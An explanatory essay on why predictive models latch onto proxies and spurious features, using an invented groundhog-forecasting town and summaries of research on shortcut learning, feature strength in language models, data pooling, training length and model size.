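Suppose two causes affect an outcome, and the weaker one raises it by 0.2 per unit. The weaker cause and the noise each have a variance of 1, and the two causes are uncorrelated. Leaving out the weaker cause adds a squared bias of 0.2² = 0.04 to the forecast, on average. Including it requires estimating its effect from n observations, which adds a variance of about 1/n. That is 0.10 with ten observations, which is more than the bias it removes, but only 0.01 with 100. The two errors are equal at 25 observations, so with fewer than about 25, the forecaster should leave out the weaker cause even though she knows it is real. At 25 observations, the typical error in the estimated effect is 0.2, as large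 as the effect itself.

Shmueli gives a general condition, due to Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007). For a single omitted feature, it amounts to leaving the feature out whenever

n < σ² / (β² × v),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, β is the feature's effect, and v is the part of the feature's variance that the remaining features can't account for. If the noise variance is 4 instead of 1, the threshold in the example rises from 25 observations to 100. Halving the effect to 0.1 does the same. If the omitted cause has a correlation of 0.9 with the feature that stays in, v drops to 0.19 and the threshold rises to about 130.

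In that last case, the remaining feature is partly a proxy for the omitted cause. Because the two rise and fall together, the feature's coefficient, the number by which the fitted formula multiplies it, includes some of the omitted cause's effect. The coefficient therefore misestimates the feature's own effect, but it is the right number to use for forecasting.

With enough data, this advantage of the wrong model goes away in Shmueli's worked case, which assumes that the causes are measured exactly. She quotes two statisticians, Konishi and Kitagawa, who think that finding the true structure and predicting well might not differ significantly given unlimited or noiseless data. But she attributes the whole difference between explaining and predicting to measurements being imperfect stand-ins for what a theory is about. A larger sample makes the estimated coefficients more precise but doesn't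 make a bad thermometer more accurate, so ice cream sales would still help the lifeguard after a million days of data.

Predictive success is therefore poor evidence that a model is true. Shmueli gives the example of Ptolemaic astronomy, in which the sun and planets circle the Earth. Navigators used it until recently, long after astronomers had abandoned it. Similarly, Del Giudice (2024) says modern prediction methods are popular largely because they often predict new outcomes better than classical procedures, which were designed to represent causal relations correctly.

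### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy predicts an outcome well only if every link between them is strong. The strengths of the links multiply, so one weak link is enough to ruin a forecast. If the invented groundhog had a shadow in 60% of cold years and 40% of mild ones, the shadow rule would be right only 56% of the time, even though the weather pattern affected the outcome as much as before.

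The links have to stay the same, and so does the frequency of cold patterns. If the climate warmed until only one year in five had a cold pattern, while every probability within a cold or a mild year stayed the same, the shadow rule would still be right 62% of the time. A town that checked only the rule's accuracy would therefore miss the change. But the probability of a long winter after a shadow would fall from 0.62 to 0.42, making an early spring the better forecast whether or not the groundhog saw its shadow. Forecasting an early spring every year would be right 68% of the time, so the town would do better to ignore the shadow, even though both links were intact.

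A signal also gives good predictions only if nobody tampers with it. Covering the groundhog's burrow would stop the shadows without shortening any winter. The Andean farmers don't have this problem, because planting potatoes later doesn't affect the Pleiades. But their forecasts could fail if something other than cloud dimmed the stars. Street lamps in the village could make the stars look dim every June, and the farmers would then plant late even in good years.

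### What could justify expecting a link to last?

A forecaster rarely knows in advance whether a link will hold. The statistician Thomas Lumley discusses this problem in a blog post, *Do predictive models need to be causal?* (2026). His initial answer is that of course they don't. A formula that adds up features, each multiplied by a coefficient, can give good forecasts even if none of the coefficients measures its feature's effect on the outcome. But the coefficients need to be about the same in use as they were in the training data, and there must be a reason to expect that.

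Random sampling can justify predicting from a signal that has no causal effect. If a tax office audits a random sample of this year's returns and learns which features go with errors, it can use those features to predict errors in the rest of this year's returns. The relationships in the sample match those in all the returns because the office chose the sample at random, and nobody has to know what causes them. Lumley adds that this works in the short term. A town can't justify a forecast of next winter this way, because it can't draw a random sample that includes future winters.

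Otherwise, Lumley argues, the relationship has to hold for causal reasons, though the feature needn't cause the outcome. People with a hangover this weekend are more likely to drink next weekend, even though the hangover itself, if it has any effect, probably discourages them. The prediction works because drinking caused the hangover and drinking one week is connected, plausibly causally, with drinking the next. Lumley doesn't drive, but he used to receive advertisements for cheap car insurance because of his good credit score. He thinks a good score probably does predict low risk for causal reasons, even though it doesn't make anyone drive carefully.

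His conclusion that "causality is all we've got" is weaker than it sounds. He claims only that a cause has to exist, and a forecaster may benefit from it without knowing what it is. The Andean farmers had centuries of June observations, and a correlation that has lasted that long probably has a cause behind it. But they can't tell from a long record which changes the correlation would survive.

Lumley describes a well-known dataset for predicting whether a mushroom is edible from its appearance and habitat. It covers North American species from two groups, Lepiota and Agaricus, and a model fitted with standard software predicts edibility very well within those groups. But gill colour has no effect on whether a mushroom is poisonous, and outside the two groups the model would classify some death caps as edible, a mistake that could kill someone.

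Lumley treats such correlations as a partial exception to his rule. An ancestral mushroom that happened to gain or lose a toxin also happened to have a certain look, and its descendants inherited both, so one coincidence now appears in many species. Similarly, he notes, countries with English as an official language are somewhat more likely to have a parliamentary system. The ancestor is arguably a common cause of the look and the toxin in all its descendants, which would make this no exception. But El Niño renews its correlation each time it brings cloud in June and drought afterwards, while nothing renews the link between gill colour and poison in an unrelated mushroom. A forager who judges an unrelated mushroom by its gill colour would be right only by luck.

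## Which of the available signals does a learning system come to rely on?

A program that learns to recognise cows from labelled photographs could use the animal, the ground it stands on or the lighting. A forager can think about which features of a mushroom ought to matter, but a neural network, the kind of program behind most current machine learning, gets its rule from many small corrections. Which features it uses depends on how those corrections work.

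### Forecast, error, adjustment

The simplest neural network multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. Suppose the invented town now has an instrument that identifies the weather pattern without error, and trains such a network on two features, the pattern and the shadow. The pattern matches the winter in 80% of years and the shadow matches it in 62%. The town writes +1 for a cold pattern, a shadow or a long winter, and −1 for the opposite. A forecast of 0 then means a 50% chance of a long winter, and a forecast of 0.6 means an 80% chance.

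Both weights start at zero. The first year on record has a cold pattern, a shadow and a long winter. The forecast is 0 and the outcome is 1, so the error is 1. The training program then adds to each weight

step size × error × value of the feature.

With a step size of 0.1, both weights rise to 0.1. The second year has a cold pattern, no shadow and a long winter. The forecast is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0, so the error is 1 again. The pattern's weight rises to 0.2, and the shadow's falls back to 0. The program goes through the whole record this way many times. The formula, which comes from calculus, changes the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. This method is called gradient descent.

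The first adjustment to a weight, averaged over a long record, is the step size times 2p − 1, where p is the share of years in which the feature matches the outcome. This is 0.06 for the pattern and 0.024 for the shadow, so both features gain weight at first. If the program makes one averaged adjustment per pass through the record, the shadow's weight rises to about 0.095 after ten passes, then falls to 0.013 after 50 and almost zero after 100. By then the pattern's weight has reached 0.6.

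The shadow loses its weight because the pattern makes it redundant, not because it has no effect on the winter. If the instrument were right in only 80% of years, the weights would settle at 0.32 for the instrument and 0.16 for the shadow, and the shadow would keep its share no matter how long training continued. If someone left the forgetful clerk's April entries in the training data, those entries would get nearly all the weight, because they match the winters almost perfectly. The adjustment depends on the error, the feature's value and the step size, not on whether the feature causes the outcome, results from it or shares a cause with it.

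One might conclude that the network will at least favour the most predictive feature, but even that isn't guaranteed. Suppose the clerk records the shadow as +3 or −3 instead of +1 or −1. The information is the same. But the first adjustment moves the shadow's weight three times as far, and the network then multiplies that weight by a number three times as large, so the shadow's contribution to the forecast grows nine times as fast. After one average adjustment it is 3.6 times the pattern's contribution, although the pattern is much the better predictor. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a larger network. Early in training, the network learns a spurious feature faster than the intended one if

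strength of the spurious feature × (2α − 1) > strength of the intended feature,

where α measures how closely the spurious feature goes with the outcome. At α = 0.9, a spurious feature 1.25 times as strong is enough.

The town's little network corrects this imbalance in the end, and gives the same forecasts whichever numbers the clerk used. Bigger networks often don't.

### Stars, moons and cows

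Sometimes several features each predict the training outcomes perfectly, so the training error is the same whichever one the system uses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to use location instead of shape.

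At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by the shape, go by the location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an article by some of the same researchers, says there is therefore no reason to expect a network to prefer shape to location. There was some reason to expect this network to prefer location, because it had a separate weight for every pixel and could measure location by adding up the brightness in two corners and subtracting the brightness in the other two. No such sum recognises a star wherever it appears. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

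Networks trained on real photographs can also come to rely on the background. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, and by 2020 researchers had found networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach. They had also seen a network label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The networks had learned to tell categories apart, and any feature that separates the training examples is enough for that, even if it is a small part of what makes an animal a cow. Animals can learn in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues pass on a story about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which rats barely see, but were in fact using the smell of the paint.

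### Predictivity and availability

Grass and cows occur together so often that it's hard to tell whether a network uses the grass because it predicts well or because it is easy to detect. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made artificial data in which they could vary these two properties separately. They call them predictivity, which is how often a feature indicates the right outcome, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature.

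Each example contained two hidden quantities, spread over 100 input numbers. One, the core feature, indicated the right category 90% of the time. The other was never more predictive than the core feature and was usually less so, but the researchers could multiply it to make it larger in the input, much as the clerk did with the shadow. They call it the shortcut feature, although "shortcut" otherwise describes a rule.

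The researchers trained networks on 3,200 examples and then tested them on 900 combinations of the two quantities, including many in which the two indicated different categories. They scored each network's reliance on a scale from −1, for following only the core feature, to +1, for following only the shortcut feature. Even the best possible classifier uses both features to some extent, so they subtracted its score from the network's and called the difference the shortcut bias.

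When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the larger one. They could also favour the larger feature when it was the worse predictor, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. Adding layers increased the bias when the shortcut feature was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature.

Linear networks, like the town's, can only compute weighted sums, and they had little bias. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce a bias. A hidden layer is a set of intermediate units that each compute a weighted sum of the inputs and then bend the result. A unit called a ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero. These bends let a network represent patterns that no weighted sum can, such as a category that includes both very high and very low values of a feature. They also make the size of a feature affect what the network learns.

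The researchers' theoretical account treats a very wide network as a kernel method, which forecasts a new case from the training cases most similar to it. They calculated how sensitive the forecasts are to a change in the size of each feature. In a linear network, the sensitivity is the same for both features, whatever their sizes. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, it is greater for whichever feature has the larger value of

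a × μ,

where a is the feature's size in the input and μ is how far its average lies from zero in each category, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this formula, the worse predictor comes out ahead once it is more than 1.24 times as large as the better one.

Hermann and colleagues prove that the bias exists only for very wide networks with one hidden layer, although they call it an inevitable consequence of nonlinear networks. Their proof also replaces the ReLU's similarity measure with a simpler approximation, and it establishes the direction of the bias but not its size. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect matters in practice.

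In some of those experiments, the researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours indicated the category. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle, even if its colour was the worse predictor. The researchers also used photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The type of bird gave the right answer for 99% of the training pictures, so using anything else could improve accuracy only slightly. But as the researchers made the background more predictive, the network got many more birds wrong when the background didn't match, a far larger effect than the best possible classifier would have shown. The network used the bird more when the researchers enlarged it, cut out parts of the background or removed the background's colour.

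### A proxy beside a perfect signal

Using a proxy makes sense when the better signal is unreliable, as the town's flawed instrument was. It is less clear why a network would use one when another feature is always right and just as easy to extract. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two reasons. It studies deliberately easy tasks in which a weighted sum of one set of features separates the categories perfectly, while a background feature only tends to agree with the category during training.

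The first reason concerns the size of the weights. Many rules may classify all the training examples correctly, and gradient descent, if run indefinitely, tends towards the one that gets every example right by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. Suppose most of the cows in the training images are on grass and most of the camels are on sand. A rule based on shape alone has to fit every animal, including those in awkward poses, and the researchers found that the weights it needs grow with the number of examples. If the rule also uses the background, the shape weights can be smaller, because they are needed only for the few cows on sand and camels on grass. The rule with the smallest weights overall therefore uses the background, although shape alone would have been enough.

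Nagarajan and colleagues proved limits on how much weight the background gets. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptional animals alone, divided by the size needed for all of them. With the background coded as +1 or −1, its weight is at least

1 − 2√r.

If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Swapping the background then shifts the network's output by at least 1.6, while the rule only guarantees a margin of 1, so the network will misclassify some animals. If r is 0.25 or more, the lower limit on the weight is zero or negative, so it doesn't guarantee a positive weight. A matching upper limit falls to zero as r approaches 1.

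The second reason is the early push that also gave the shadow its temporary weight. The average first adjustment to the background's weight is again proportional to 2p − 1, where p is how often the background agrees with the category. In the town's network, later adjustments soon removed the shadow's weight. But classifiers usually train on a different measure of error, which becomes tiny once an example is classified correctly by a wide margin. The adjustments then become tiny too, so the background's unwanted weight may hardly change for a very long time. In the cases the researchers analysed, the background's share of the output shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the share left after 1,000 steps doesn't halve until step 1,000,000.

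To test this separately from the effect of weight size, the researchers made two copies of every training image, one with a background cue that agreed with the category and one with a cue that disagreed. They then repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The repetition added no new images and would not have changed the rule with the smallest weights, but networks trained on the unbalanced set did worse when the cue changed. The researchers got this result with both handwritten digits and small photographs of objects.

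They also proved that, in the easy tasks they studied, a linear classifier doesn't rely on the background if neither problem is present. The researchers acknowledge that deep networks trained on ordinary data can go wrong in other ways, including when one feature is easier to extract than another.

### What makes a feature easy?

Researchers usually answer that networks learn simple features first, but they disagree about what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists the proposals. A feature might be simple if few straight lines can separate the categories, if a small network can learn it, if a weighted sum can read it off the untrained network, or if a short computer program can compute it. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases. However, size or brightness, which mattered so much in the experiments with circles and birds, isn't obviously a kind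 of simplicity.

Networks prefer simple boundaries partly because training examples can push a weight in the same direction or in opposite ones. If high values of one feature always mean "cat" and low values always mean "dog", each example pushes that feature's weight the same way. If high and low values of another feature both mean "cat" and middling values mean "dog", the push from one example will often undo the push from another. That feature's weights then grow slowly, even if it predicts the label perfectly. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) gives this explanation, drawing on earlier proofs. It also describes a result in which a strong feature weakens the network's response to another feature.

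*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of features in terms of compression. Each rule has a total length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down plus the number needed to record the outcomes it fails to predict, and an ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest total. It picks a more complicated rule only when there are enough examples for the bits saved on outcomes to exceed the extra bits needed to write the rule down. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, networks switched between features much as this calculation predicts.

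In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) used a common test in which they trained a deep network on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the number. The network classified 99.9% of new coloured digits correctly, but only 38.4% of ordinary ones. A network too simple to learn much about shape did almost as well as the deep one on the coloured digits. Dagaev and colleagues treat a simple network's success on a hard problem as a warning sign, because an unexpectedly easy solution probably relies on a shortcut.

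How easily a system learns a feature also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two formulas for adjusting a model in response to its errors, ordinary gradient descent and a newer method called Muon, using digits with a misleading pixel added. Gradient descent concentrated on the stronger feature. When the pixel was faint, that feature was the digit, and gradient descent gave better results than Muon. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent concentrated on the pixel, while Muon learned both features together and did better.

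Which features a system learns also seems to depend on the type of network. Paren used features made of strings of bits, where the outcome depended on whether an odd number of bits in certain hidden positions were 1. A longer string made the feature harder to learn, and randomly reversing some outcomes made it less predictive. Transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, learned unreliable features well but had difficulty with long strings, even ones that predicted perfectly. Plain layered networks were better with long strings and worse with unreliable features. Other differences between the networks could also have contributed to these results, because at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many adjustable numbers, and the two networks had different training settings.

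Networks may only appear to prefer simple patterns. *Position* (2026), a paper on how networks change during training, suggests that they may learn frequent patterns first. If the frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, are mostly simple, learning them first would look like a preference for simplicity.

### Which features win in language models

Text contains shortcuts as well. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), which covered three languages, found that programs for detecting fake news and sarcasm relied on text length.

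A model that writes out its reasoning can still rely on a clue that only happens to match the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trained models on worked solutions that contained a planted clue to the answer. In one case the clue was a number from an intermediate step, and in another it was whether the answer came at an odd or even position in the text. When the clue stopped matching the answer, the models usually still gave the answer it pointed to. Models that split the problem into separate parts stayed accurate, but the researchers had hidden the clue from them, so they couldn't have relied on it.

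A broader experiment tried to rank the features of a text by how readily a language model learns them. The researchers used 37 features with two values each, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or English, whether it contains computer code, and whether it is true. They took the features in pairs and trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on examples in which the two always went together. For instance, the model might learn to put Spanish code in category X and English prose in category Y. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. If the model had learned to sort by language, it would put the Spanish prose in X, but if it had learned to sort by whether the text contained code, it would put the Spanish prose in Y.

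In this example the model followed the language. The researchers measured how far it favoured one feature over the other in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds it gave to one category against the other, averaged over the two new kinds of passage. They then looked for a single number per feature, its strength, such that

margin of feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

The difference between two players' chess ratings predicts the result of their game in much the same way. To check the strengths, the researchers calculated them from all the pairs except one and predicted the winner of the pair left out. They were right for 92.4% of pairs, and for 96.5% with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of an unchanged model. The ranking was also similar in four other language models, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 for models trained in the first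 way.

The strongest features included the language of a passage and "leetspeak", which replaces some letters with digits. Both affect nearly every word. Lying, harmful advice and flattery that endorses a user's mistake were among the weakest, although harmful advice was stronger in a larger model. A lie detector trained on examples in which the lies are also more emotional could therefore end up detecting emotion.

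These results need some caution. An AI system did most of the work. The person who directed it thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

The exceptions also count against the idea that each feature has one fixed strength. The model relied on mood when it learned to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones, but on confidence when it learned to separate confident, sad passages from hesitant, happy ones. When two features were about equally strong, the model often used neither, giving the same answer to almost every passage in about 40% of those training runs.

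## What do more data and longer training improve, and what do they leave unchanged?

When a system relies on the wrong feature, people often suggest training it on more data, which can mean several things. The invented town keeps its record as a table, with a row for each year and a column for each thing the clerk writes down. The town can add rows by waiting, add columns by observing more each February, or copy the records of other towns, where conditions are different. More years improve its forecasts up to a point. More columns and more towns can improve them a great deal, but can also make them worse.

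### More years

A longer record gives a more precise hit rate. If a forecaster is right in a share p of years, the 95% margin of error on the hit rate observed over n years is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For a hit rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 22 percentage points after 20 years and 4 points after 500. Halving the margin takes four times as many years.

The invented groundhog's shadow matches the winter in 62% of years, so 20 years are far too few to tell it from a coin. Suppose the town will call the shadow informative only if a coin would produce a record as far from 50%, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Suppose it also wants an 80% chance of passing this test if the shadow really is right 62% of the time. The number of years it needs is roughly

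n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²,

which comes to 134. A signal that is right 55% of the time would take about 780 years. Punxsutawney's ceremony, with fewer than 140 forecasts on record, is barely old enough to reveal a 62% signal and far too young to reveal a 55% one.

The town can benefit from the shadow long before it has proof. Suppose it follows the shadow's prediction or the opposite, whichever has been right more often so far. After five years, it has a 28% chance of using the worse rule, and its expected accuracy is 55%. Expected accuracy rises to 59% after 21 years and 61.8% after 101, but it never passes 62%, because even the better rule is right only 62% of the time. The limit would be the same if the shadow caused the long winters, and even a ten-thousand-year record of only shadows and winters wouldn't show whether it did.

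More cases of the same kind don't protect against distribution shift. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) gives the example of a home pregnancy test that is tested on teenagers and then used on middle-aged women. Testing another thousand teenagers would give a more precise estimate of the error rate for teenagers, but the test might still do worse on older women.

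### More columns

The town could predict much better by recording something other than shadows. A map of air pressure that showed the weather pattern exactly would raise the town's accuracy to 80% and make the shadow redundant, which no number of additional years of shadow records could do.

Adding columns makes coincidental matches more likely. An irrelevant yes-or-no signal that is right half the time has about one chance in a million of matching 20 winters in a row (1/2²⁰). If the clerk records a million such signals, about one of them will have a perfect 20-year record. After 40 years, the chance that any of the million is still perfect is about one in a million. Each additional year adds a row and halves the expected number of perfect matches, so a modest number of rows can offset a huge number of columns.

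Imperfect signals are harder to distinguish from irrelevant ones. After 134 years, about 3,700 of the million irrelevant signals would match the winter at least 62% of the time, the rate expected of the shadow. So the 134-year calculation only works for a signal the town picked in advance. If the town found the shadow by searching through a million candidates, it would have to divide the 5% risk of a false alarm among all of them and would need about 680 years, five times as long as for a single signal.

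Setter (2015), in *Spurious Correlations*, ran a small simulation of the same problem, using tables of random numbers with ten observations of each variable. The proportion of chance correlations stayed constant as the number of variables rose from 100 to 10,000. But the number of pairs rose from 4,950 to about 50 million, so there were about 10,000 times as many chance correlations.

### Must large databases contain meaningless correlations?

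In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) argue that Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, was mathematically wrong when he wrote in 2008 that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". They use Ramsey theory, which studies how large a collection must be before some pattern in it becomes unavoidable.

Suppose the clerk writes 1 for a long winter and 0 for an early spring. In the eight-year record 01100110, no three equally spaced years have the same outcome, but adding a ninth year always produces such a trio. If the new digit is 0, years 1, 5 and 9 match, and if it is 1, years 3, 6 and 9 do. All 512 possible nine-year records contain at least one such trio. A resident could mistake it for a cycle in the weather, although coin tosses would have produced one just as surely. Van der Waerden's theorem extends the result to any number of equally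 spaced years with the same outcome, provided the record is long enough. Ramsey's theorem gives a similar result for relations between things. For example, any six people at a party include either three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to one another.

Calude and Longo then argue that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, a definition much narrower than the statistical one, which would not cover the barometer. They count a string of digits as random if no program shorter than the string can produce it. Very few strings can be compressed much. For example, fewer than one in 10⁸² strings of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6%. Almost all possible large databases are therefore close to random, yet every one of them contains regularities.

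The theorems are sound, but this conclusion depends on counting every possible database equally, and real data isn't drawn at random from all of them. Weather records and photographs have a lot of structure, which is why compression programs can shrink them. We therefore can't use the argument to determine what share of the correlations in an actual weather record are coincidences.

Van der Waerden's theorem guarantees that some outcome will recur at regular intervals in a long enough record, but it doesn't show that longer records make any particular coincidence more likely, such as shadows matching winters. For a signal chosen in advance, more years make a misleading match less likely. People find more coincidences when they search through more possible patterns. Calude and Longo add that no algorithm can distinguish the unavoidable correlations from the others. New data can still help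 expose a coincidence, because a cycle found in past coin tosses has only an even chance of predicting the next one.

The argument also doesn't show that forecasters need to know causes. Calude and Longo say they are arguing against the idea that searching for correlations could replace science, not against data analysis itself. Their theorems support the more modest conclusion that finding a pattern in a large database is not by itself evidence that the pattern will continue.

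### Records from other places

A coincidence in one town's record is unlikely to reappear in another's. Records from elsewhere can also show where a proxy stops working. Suppose the invented town's record is combined with an equally long one from a town that has the same weather but holds its ceremony under television lights, so the groundhog casts a shadow every year. Half the winters there are long. In the combined record, a long winter follows a shadow 54% of the time, down from 62%. The pressure map would predict equally well in both towns, so a program given both features would be more likely to rely on the map.

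Even a few training cases that break a correlation can be enough to keep a network from relying on it. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) tested networks on data in which one yes-or-no variable influenced another. The networks had to predict the first variable without relying on signs of the second. Some of the training data came from interventions, in which the researchers set the second variable themselves so that it no longer went with the first. When the task was easy, ordinary training lost little accuracy until these cases fell to about 1% of the data. On harder tasks, adding more of them steadily reduced the networks' reliance on the second variable.

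But combining records can also create a correlation that neither record contained. In a hypothetical mountain town, 80% of years have a shadow and 80% have a long winter, while in a coastal town both figures are 20%. Within each town, the shadow and the winter are unrelated. If someone mixes equal numbers of years from both without noting the town, a long winter follows 68% of shadows, because most years with a shadow came from the mountain town. A program trained on this mixture would predict a long winter after a shadow and a short one otherwise, and would be right 68% of the time in either town. Always predicting a long winter in the mountains and never predicting one on the coast would be right 80% of the time in each town.

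Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found this problem in chest X-rays. They used data from four sources, which they call hospitals, and trained networks to recognise seven diseases, the presence of any of them, and the absence of any finding. For each task, they compared a network trained on one hospital's images with a network trained on images from that hospital and a second one, and tested both networks on both hospitals. The added images therefore came from a hospital where the network was tested. They divided the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the condition was present, and scored each network by its accuracy on its worst group.

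Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. When the researchers kept the total number of images the same, it lowered the score in 51%. Part of the benefit of a second hospital therefore came from having more images.

They attribute this to the networks using the hospital as a clue to the disease, much as the network in the metal-token study had. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of the images from one hospital and 1.3% of those from another. The hospital was also easy to recognise. From a patch of just 8 by 8 pixels, a network trained to identify the hospital picked the right one out of four 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In 37 of the 47 comparisons that got worse, accuracy rose on the cases where relying on this clue would give the right answer and fell on those where it would give the wrong one.

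Some of the harm may simply come from training on a smaller share of sick patients, which could make a network less likely to report disease at any hospital. The harm tended to be greatest when the added hospital had a lower rate of disease. The networks also performed poorly to begin with, with a median worst-group accuracy of only 16% for pneumonia. But when the researchers removed healthy patients' images until both hospitals had the same rate of disease, the score improved in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt. This supports their explanation, although the two-hospital network beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those cases. In the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing lowered the score 26 times, probably because it removed training images.

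The result is consistent with the earlier pneumonia study by Zech and his colleagues, which found that training on two sources improved average accuracy. A network can do better on average while missing more of the sick patients in one hospital.

Training on a variety of misleading cues can also have a drawback. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two models that answer questions about images, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on examples of many different spurious correlations. As the share of these examples grew, both models got better at handling kinds of spurious correlation they hadn't seen, but worse on ordinary images. The paper suggests that they may have learned new shortcuts. For instance, a model could learn to reject the answer the obvious cue points to, which would be a mistake whenever the cue is right.

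### Training for longer

Training for longer usually means going through the same data more times. In the town's simple network, this eventually removed the weight the shadow had gained early on. But in the classifiers that Nagarajan and colleagues studied, the unwanted weight shrank extremely slowly.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* derives that, if a shortcut is strong enough, the network's error on cases that fit the shortcut falls from the start of training, while its error on cases that contradict the shortcut at first rises above the level it had before training.

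*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the process further in a network with one hidden layer. Each example is a list of inputs, each +1 or −1. The right answer depends on whether the first two inputs differ, and neither is useful alone. A third input agrees with the answer in most examples, so a network can do well by copying it. The network receives new examples at every step, so longer training here also means more data of the same kind.

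The third input's weights grow exponentially from almost the beginning. The weights for the real rule also grow, but from a much smaller starting value. Once the network classifies typical examples confidently, they barely change its weights, and it can then learn the real rule only from the exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on typical examples and 0% on exceptions, even after enough training that the same network would have learned the real rule if there had been no shortcut. The proof doesn't cover longer training.

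When exceptions are more common, longer training helps. In simulations with 100 inputs, some of the network's units learned the real rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula, for a simplified network with a single unit, for how long the real rule takes to catch up. If λ is the share of exceptions and w is the initial strength of the real rule, the time is proportional to

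ln(√g / w) / (2 × λ × (1 − λ) × g), where g = ln((1 − λ) / λ).

With w at 0.01, reducing the exceptions from 10% of the data to 1% makes the wait nearly five times as long, and reducing them to 0.1% makes it about 32 times as long. These numbers are only a rough guide because the simplification leaves out a lot, but they suggest that adding exceptions to the data could greatly reduce the training needed.

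### Using a larger model

A large network can also deal with exceptions by memorising them. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. Blonde men were rare in the data, so the networks could use gender as a shortcut. The researchers gave rare groups extra weight in training so that every combination of gender and hair colour counted equally.

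The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on the group it did worst on. The largest networks got every training photograph right and had lower average error on new ones, but their worst-group error was over 60%. The pattern was the same for photographs of birds on misleading backgrounds, where the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6% and the best large model had one of 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a network has to memorise. In one of their simulations, 3,000 training examples had a spurious feature that was easy to read and matched the answer 90% of the time, so a network using it had to memorise the 300 exceptions. The real feature worked equally well for every group but was so noisy that even the best rule based on it would get about 16% of examples wrong, leaving about 480 to memorise. Gradient descent tends to fit every example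 with the smallest weights possible, which usually means memorising fewer examples, so the large networks used the spurious feature. Small networks couldn't memorise the exceptions, and because training counted errors on rare groups more heavily, they had to use the real feature.

If this explanation is right, the harm should disappear when the groups are equal in size, because a model relying on the spurious feature would then have to memorise 1,500 examples. This happened in the simulation, where the large models did better than the small ones on the worst group. With the celebrity photographs, the researchers discarded all but 3.4% of the data to make the groups equal. A large network trained on the remaining data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, far lower than that of the small network trained on all the data, and its average error was about the same.

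The finding applies to training that gives rare groups extra weight, which requires knowing which examples belong to those groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that training without the extra weight gave poor worst-group results at every model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) also studied training without the extra weight, using several types of image and text network. Larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better, especially if they had already been trained on other data.

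The effect of network size also depends on the difficulty of the task. In Sreekumar and Boddeti's experiments, larger networks relied less on the misleading variable when the correct rule was complicated but learnable. They relied on it more when the categories overlapped, so that no rule could be right every time, especially if few examples broke the link between that variable and the category. This fits the memorisation account, since a network that uses the real feature has more examples to memorise when the categories overlap.

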